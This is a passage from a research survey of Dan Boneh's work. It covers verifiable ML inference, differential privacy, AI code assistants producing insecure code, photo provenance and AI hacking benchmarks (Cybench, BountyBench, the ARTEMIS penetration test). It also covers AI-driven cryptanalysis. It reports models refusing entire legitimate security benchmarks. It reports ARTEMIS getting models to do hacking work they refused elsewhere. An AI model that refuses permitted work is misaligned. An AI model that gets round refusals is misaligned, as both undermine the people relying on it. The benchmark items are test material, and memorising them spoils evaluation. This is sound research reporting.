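Checking a claimed product AB this way takes 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices, while computing AB by the standard method takes n³. With n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications instead of 1 billion. A correct answer always passes the check.

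For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. The secure processor picks s = (2, 3) and computes Bs = (28, 38), then A(Bs) = (104, 236). It also computes Cs = (104, 239). The two results don't match, so it rejects C. The test would miss this error only if the second number in s were zero. Slalom picks the numbers in s from a range of about a million and runs the test twice for each layer of the network. For a network with 50 layers, a wrong result has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing.

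Slalom can also hide the user's data from the GPU, with a form of the blinding that protected OpenSSL's RSA keys. The secure processor adds a random number r to the input x before sending it. Because matrix multiplication is linear, the GPU's result for x + r is the result for x plus the result for r. The secure processor then subtracts the result for r, which it computed in advance. For example, with a single weight of 3 and arithmetic modulo 11, the processor can hide x = 4 by picking r = 9 and sending 4 + 9 = 2. The GPU returns 3 × 2 = 6. The processor subtracts 3 × 9 = 5 and gets 1, which is 3 × 4 modulo 11.

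On Intel's secure hardware, Slalom ran VGG16 about 20 times faster with checking than the secure processor alone, and about 11 times faster with both checking and privacy. The gain was smaller for MobileNet, which needs little computation per layer. With checking alone, the standard version ran 3.6 times faster and a modified one 6.4 times faster. The speed-ups with privacy leave out the preparation, in which the secure processor computes the answer for every r itself. It can use each r only once, so the method suits services with quiet periods between bursts of requests.

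Slalom does not hide the model from the GPU, and its privacy method does not work for training because the weights change after every batch of data. Slalom also depends on secure hardware, and researchers had already found side-channel attacks on Intel's. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) mention that Nvidia's newer H100 GPU has its own trusted environment, which weakens the case for splitting the work. They add that users lose all protection if an attacker extracts the attestation key, which vouches for the hardware, from even one such GPU.

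### Learning from private data

Slalom protects the data that people send to a finished model, but a model can also reveal the data used to train it. Differential privacy limits this leak. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is a privacy budget, not the pixel limit above. With ε = 3, adding one person's record can make a given result at most about 20 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The standard training method caps each record's influence on every update and then adds random noise, which makes the model less accurate.

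Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, measured this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With the privacy parameter ε set to 3, the best neural network that learned directly from the pixels classified 59.2% of the test images correctly. They compared it with models that use a much older technique, in which fixed mathematical filters extract features such as edges. A linear model using these features reached 67.0%, and a small neural network using them reached 69.3%. Without differential privacy, networks that learn from pixels are more accurate than both feature-based models.

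Tramèr and Boneh found that the simpler models' speed of learning mattered more than their smaller number of parameters, which might have reduced the noise they needed. On two other image sets, the linear model did better than the neural network despite having more parameters. Private training has to proceed in small steps so that the noise averages out, and good features let a model learn a lot from a limited number of them.

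Tramèr and Boneh found two ways to outperform the fixed filters. One was to collect about ten times as much private training data, which is rarely possible in fields such as medicine. The other was to learn the features from public images first. A linear model using features learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs reached 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2, compared with 95% without privacy. This method needs public data that resembles the private data. The privacy figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Tramèr and Boneh, like most earlier researchers, did not count the information that leaks when someone tries many settings on the same data and keeps the best.

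Later research has supported the main finding. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) cites it alongside newer work on features from synthetic data and on feature preprocessing, and concludes that better features are essential to effective private learning.

### Do AI assistants make code less secure?

Boneh's next major study in this area examined people who use AI. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Neil Perry, Megha Srivastava, Deepak Kumar and Boneh gave programmers security-related tasks and let some of them use an AI model. Perry and Srivastava led the work.

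They recruited 54 people and kept the results of 47, after excluding those who failed a screening question or dropped out. Of these, 66% were undergraduates, 19% graduate students and 15% professional programmers. They randomly assigned 33 people to the group with the assistant and 14 to the control group. The assistant was OpenAI's codex-davinci-002, a model for writing code. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours.

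Perry and colleagues dropped one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague. For each of the other five, the table shows the share of participants whose solution had no security mistakes.

| Task | Language | With assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | Python | 12% | 29% |
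| Add an entry to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

The assistant often produced code that worked but was unsafe. For the folder task, its code typically checked that a file's path began with the right folder name but did not catch paths that start there and lead elsewhere. For the database task, its code often put the user's text directly into a command, which lets an attacker add their own commands. This flaw appeared in 36% of solutions in the assistant group and 7% in the control group. The result for the C task was inconclusive, partly because the assistant kept answering in other programming languages.

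On every task, people with the assistant also rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Within the assistant group, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code, with average trust ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 on the folder task. One participant, unsure about a detail of a key, decided, "I'll trust my AI for now". Participants had substantially changed the assistant's output in 87% of the secure solutions.

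The results suggest that using the assistant led to less secure code, but the statistical evidence is inconclusive and weaker than the paper's summary implies. The control group had only 14 people, so each accounts for about 7 percentage points. Simple comparisons found significant differences on particular points, such as insecure encryption (p = 0.017). But when Perry and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for security training, student status and programming experience, the assistant's effect across all tasks had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. No single task showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

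Perry and colleagues acknowledged that students solving timed exercises may not behave like professional developers, who have more reason to test their code and may know more about security. Other early results were milder. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), an experiment on C code found about 10% more security bugs among people with an assistant, and a 2023 replication found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

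These figures are for models several generations old, so they are a poor guide to how often current assistants make mistakes. The finding about confidence may stay relevant longer, because a user who cannot judge whether code is secure has the same difficulty with a better assistant. Misplaced trust does less harm, though, when the code has fewer flaws.

### Checking photographs and training runs

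Boneh also worked on ways to check where a photograph came from and how a company trained a model. Some Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras can sign each picture they take, but the signature no longer matches once a newspaper crops or blurs the picture. In *VerITAS*, Datta, Chen and Boneh replaced it with a zero-knowledge proof that the published picture comes from a signed original through permitted edits. The proof reveals nothing about the removed parts. For a 30-megapixel photograph signed by a camera, making the proof takes just under an hour and costs about $2.42. If a more powerful computer signs the image, as an AI company could do for the images it generates, making the proof takes under five minutes and costs about $0.09. Readers can check either kind in about two seconds. The proof cannot show that the scene was genuine. Producing it can also take up to 120 GB of memory, according to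 Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), who designed a successor, *HyperVerITAS*, to reduce this.

To verify training, Srivastava and colleagues proposed that an independent auditor repeat the whole run and compare the results. If the two models differ, a binary search through saved checkpoints finds the first step where they diverged. But different GPUs add numbers in different orders, and the tiny rounding differences grow until even honest runs disagree. The company training the model therefore computes with extra precision, rounds the results and records which way it rounded, so that the auditor can round borderline cases the same way. This gave identical models on three types of Nvidia GPU, and the company's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual. On one network, a training step took 6 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for a rival method based on zero-knowledge proofs. Unlike that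 method, theirs requires everyone to trust an auditor, and the company must share its model with the auditor. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and they left training across many machines to future work.

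## AI agents that hack and AI that finds cryptographic weaknesses, 2024 to 2026

In the code-assistant study, Boneh and colleagues looked at people who use AI. From 2024 he also co-authored three studies measuring what AI agents can break into by themselves. In 2026 he took part in two efforts to handle new attacks on cryptography.

### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In each challenge, the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. The challenges cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and forensics.

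Zhang and colleagues rated difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Other collections used the points organisers assigned before the contest. Zhang and colleagues connected each of eight models to a Linux machine. The model issued a command, read the output and chose the next command, for up to 15 rounds.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 of the 40 challenges (17.5%), GPT-4o solved 5, and Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 4 each. Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22b and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 3 each, and Llama 3 70B solved 2. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

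Because most attempts failed, Zhang and colleagues also split each challenge into subtasks, questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the login details. This allowed partial credit and showed differences that were not visible in the main score. On average, o1-preview answered 46.8% of these questions correctly, more than any other model, although it had solved only 10% of the challenges unaided.

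According to the paper's list of contributions, Boneh provided overall guidance, "especially in cybersecurity", including on the project's conception, direction and framing. He did not run the experiments.

*Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 100% on a subset of 35 Cybench challenges. Anthropic decided that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about its best models.

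Researchers can still use a saturated benchmark to compare costs and safeguards. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) let most models spend up to $2.10 per attempt on 39 of the challenges. With that limit, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at $1.16 per solved challenge, and DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% at $1.45. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 attempts, so its score reflects Anthropic's restrictions rather than its ability.

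A captured flag is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of six models' attempts. On Cybench, the records showed a real exploit for only about 62% of the captured flags. Memorised answers seem to explain few of the other cases. Of the 127 flags across four benchmarks that first appeared in an agent's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the agent had worked out 115 and remembered 9.

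In newer competitions, the fastest team's time may no longer measure how hard a challenge is for humans, because the team may have used AI. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-assisted teams solving some challenges faster than any human plausibly could.

### BountyBench

Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles that test only attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that such tests leave out how AI may help defenders. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested both attack and defense on real software. Boneh is one of its 33 authors.

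They set up 25 open-source systems containing 40 known flaws. Companies and other organisations had paid the people who reported these flaws "bug bounties" of between $10 and $30,485 each. For each flaw, the agent had three separate tasks: find a flaw without being told what to look for, exploit a described flaw, and repair a described flaw without breaking the software.

Finding flaws is the hardest task to grade, because an agent may report something real, trivial or imaginary. The grading program runs the agent's exploit on the original software and on copies with a known flaw repaired. If the exploit works on the original but fails on a repaired copy, the agent has found that flaw.

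The table gives success rates with up to three attempts per task. Zhang and colleagues built the "custom" agents themselves, on the Cybench design.

| Agent | Find | Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
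| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

The best agent at finding flaws found 5 of the 40, worth $3,720 in bounties. The commercial coding agents were much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them, but this is weak evidence that AI favours defenders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these agents did well at repair because they come with code-editing tools. The repair task also told the agent what was wrong, whereas a real defender has to find the flaw first.

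The paper values the agents' combined work at $9,700 for finding flaws and $69,508 for repairing them. These totals add up the results of all eight agents, so a flaw that three agents repaired counts three times. They exclude the damage that a successful exploit could cause.

An agent also usually gets no credit for discovering a flaw that nobody has added to the benchmark, and a repair can pass every check and still break something else. Adding one system or task can take tens of hours of manual work, which makes it hard to keep the benchmark up to date.

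BountyBench's scores date from spring 2025. In November 2026, the top model scored 80.36% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), another test of finding and repairing flaws. The two tests are not directly comparable, but BountyBench's low scores for finding flaws are unlikely to reflect current agents' ability.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

In penetration testing, an organisation lets someone attack its systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which Boneh also co-wrote, compared people and AI agents at this work on the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines in daily use.

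Lin and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each and compared up to ten hours of their work with the agents'. They tested six existing agent set-ups and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs several others at once. A researcher watched every agent session and could stop it, and university staff monitored the network. All the agents stayed within the permitted systems.

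Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty plus a severity weight, from 1 for a minor informational finding to 8 for a critical flaw. The best professional scored 111.4. The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. Its rank depended little on the formula, since it would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone.

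The other version of ARTEMIS, which used only GPT-5, came seventh with a score of 53.2. The best existing agent beat only two professionals. Three existing set-ups found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

The paper's summary compares a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. However, the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional, and neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the people who supervised it.

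ARTEMIS submitted more false findings than the professionals. It also struggled with graphical interfaces, which caused it to miss a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it found a flaw on an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers wouldn't load the page.

The university's staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, which made it easier than a real attack. But most penetration tests last one to two weeks, so ten hours may understate what professionals can do. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample was too small for reliable statistical tests. OpenAI, whose models several of the agents used, helped fund the work with an unrestricted gift.

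### Should researchers publish hacking agents?

All three teams released their code, which attackers can also use. In the Cybench paper, Zhang and colleagues conceded that publication might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents, and noted that some other researchers had withheld details of their work.

They gave four reasons for publishing anyway. Defenders already benefit from public attack tools such as Metasploit. Similar agents were already available, so one more would add little risk. Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, and other scientists need to be able to reproduce the results. The two later papers make much the same case.

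This reply is convincing for the tests themselves, because the Cybench challenges and the BountyBench flaws were already public, and before Lin and colleagues' paper appeared, the university had repaired every flaw their participants found. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes have also used Cybench to test a model before its release, according to the BountyBench paper.

The case for releasing the agents is weaker. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that agents posed limited risk because they could not complete difficult tasks, but agents can now complete such tasks. ARTEMIS outperformed every existing agent in the comparison and got models to do work they had refused in other set-ups, so it is hard to call the added risk minimal. Any advantage it gave attackers was probably short-lived, though. RAND found that people without security expertise can now solve hard challenges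 with an ordinary coding agent, including some that novices using 2025 chatbots could not solve.

### Quantum attacks on cryptocurrencies

Publishing an attack on cryptography raises a similar problem, because replacing a broken system can take years. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* by publishing the computing resources an attack would need but not the details of the attack. Boneh is one of the nine authors, most of whom work at Google.

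Bitcoin and Ethereum use signatures based on an elliptic curve called secp256k1. A large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from the public one and spend the owner's money. Babbush and colleagues estimated that this would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which is nearly 20 times lower than earlier estimates. No machine of this size exists. If someone built one with fast enough hardware, it could find a private key about nine minutes after the public key became visible. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes redirect a payment before it was recorded.

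Google's researchers had previously published their attack circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer. This time they kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had them. The proof covers the circuit for adding two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the attack's computation.

They first published a hash of the secret circuit, a short fingerprint that fits only that circuit. A program then ran the circuit on 9,000 test inputs and checked the answers. The inputs came from hashing the circuit itself, so the researchers could not choose easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1% of inputs would have less than one chance in 10³⁹ of passing 9,000 random tests. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the program accepted a circuit of the stated size and reveals almost nothing else about the circuit.

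The proof is better evidence than a bare claim, but it covers only part of the result. The figures of 500,000 qubits and nine minutes also depend on assumptions about future hardware, such as an error rate of one in a thousand. The proof is reliable only if the program behind it is correct, and the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in an earlier version. Other researchers cannot study or improve the circuit because they cannot see it.

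Babbush and colleagues called for cryptocurrencies to move to post-quantum cryptography without delay. Owners who have lost their keys cannot move their coins, and the paper estimates that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins are vulnerable.

### The review group and the lattice results

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used secret-key cipher. Its Claude Mythos model produced both, according to Green (2026) in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*.

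In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises on how to disclose a break and prepare for the next one, appeared the same weekend. Boneh and Green are among its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that an Anthropic employee announced the group online but said it was independent of the company. The group did not say on its website how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

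In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) urged caution about the rumours and distinguished results that cryptographers would publish, even sensational ones, from results that break real traffic. The results in Anthropic's lattice papers, published on 30 November, did not break real traffic.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, distinguishes two kinds of lattice. An unstructured lattice comes from a table of unrelated random numbers, so a block of 256 rows and 256 columns contains 65,536 independent numbers. In a structured lattice, the first row of the block determines all the others, which are shifted copies of it with some signs changed, so 256 numbers are enough. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern.

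ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main American standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures, use structured lattices. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already relies on ML-KEM, according to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Anthropic's model found a faster quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. It found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, such as those in Boneh's 2010 scheme. Other results in the papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

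The new method is faster only for lattices far larger than those in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps for blocks of size n, and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). When n is 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one 2¹²⁸⁰. When n is 8,192, which is larger than any block in use, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one 2³³⁸⁰.

The real standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by using more blocks, so the new attack needs even more computation against them. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits, to break even the smallest versions. Existing attacks need far fewer operations but are still far from practical.

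CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make the real standards easier to break. Anthropic said the result made it somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

CIRG nevertheless recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because the older systems are much easier for a quantum computer to break. For example, Babbush and colleagues' attack on Bitcoin's elliptic curve needs at most 90 million (about 2²⁶) of its most resource-intensive operations.

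The group advises organisations to choose the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages them to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to design systems so that they can replace a broken scheme quickly. It asks standards bodies to approve a wider variety of schemes, including less efficient ones. It says AI companies should report which systems their models failed to break and how much effort went into the attempts. These reports would be useful because failed attacks often go unpublished.

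Anthropic had shared its results on 16 November with "several of us", according to the statement. The statement does not name them, so it is unclear whether Boneh saw the results early.

### The December announcement

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced a potentially more serious discovery (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithms, but said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

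The companies had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods. Babbush and colleagues had also withheld theirs, but the joint statement includes no zero-knowledge proof or other evidence that outsiders could check. The statement does not mention CIRG. It also names no algorithm, so readers cannot tell from it whether the weaknesses affect RSA, pairings or anything else Boneh has worked on.

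### Boneh's own views on AI

Boneh's joint work gives only limited evidence of his own views on AI risk. He and as many as 32 co-authors argued that researchers should measure AI's hacking ability and publish the tools for doing so. CIRG issued its statement as a group and attributed no part of it to him. Neither the benchmark papers nor the statement contains a forecast from Boneh about how dangerous AI will become.
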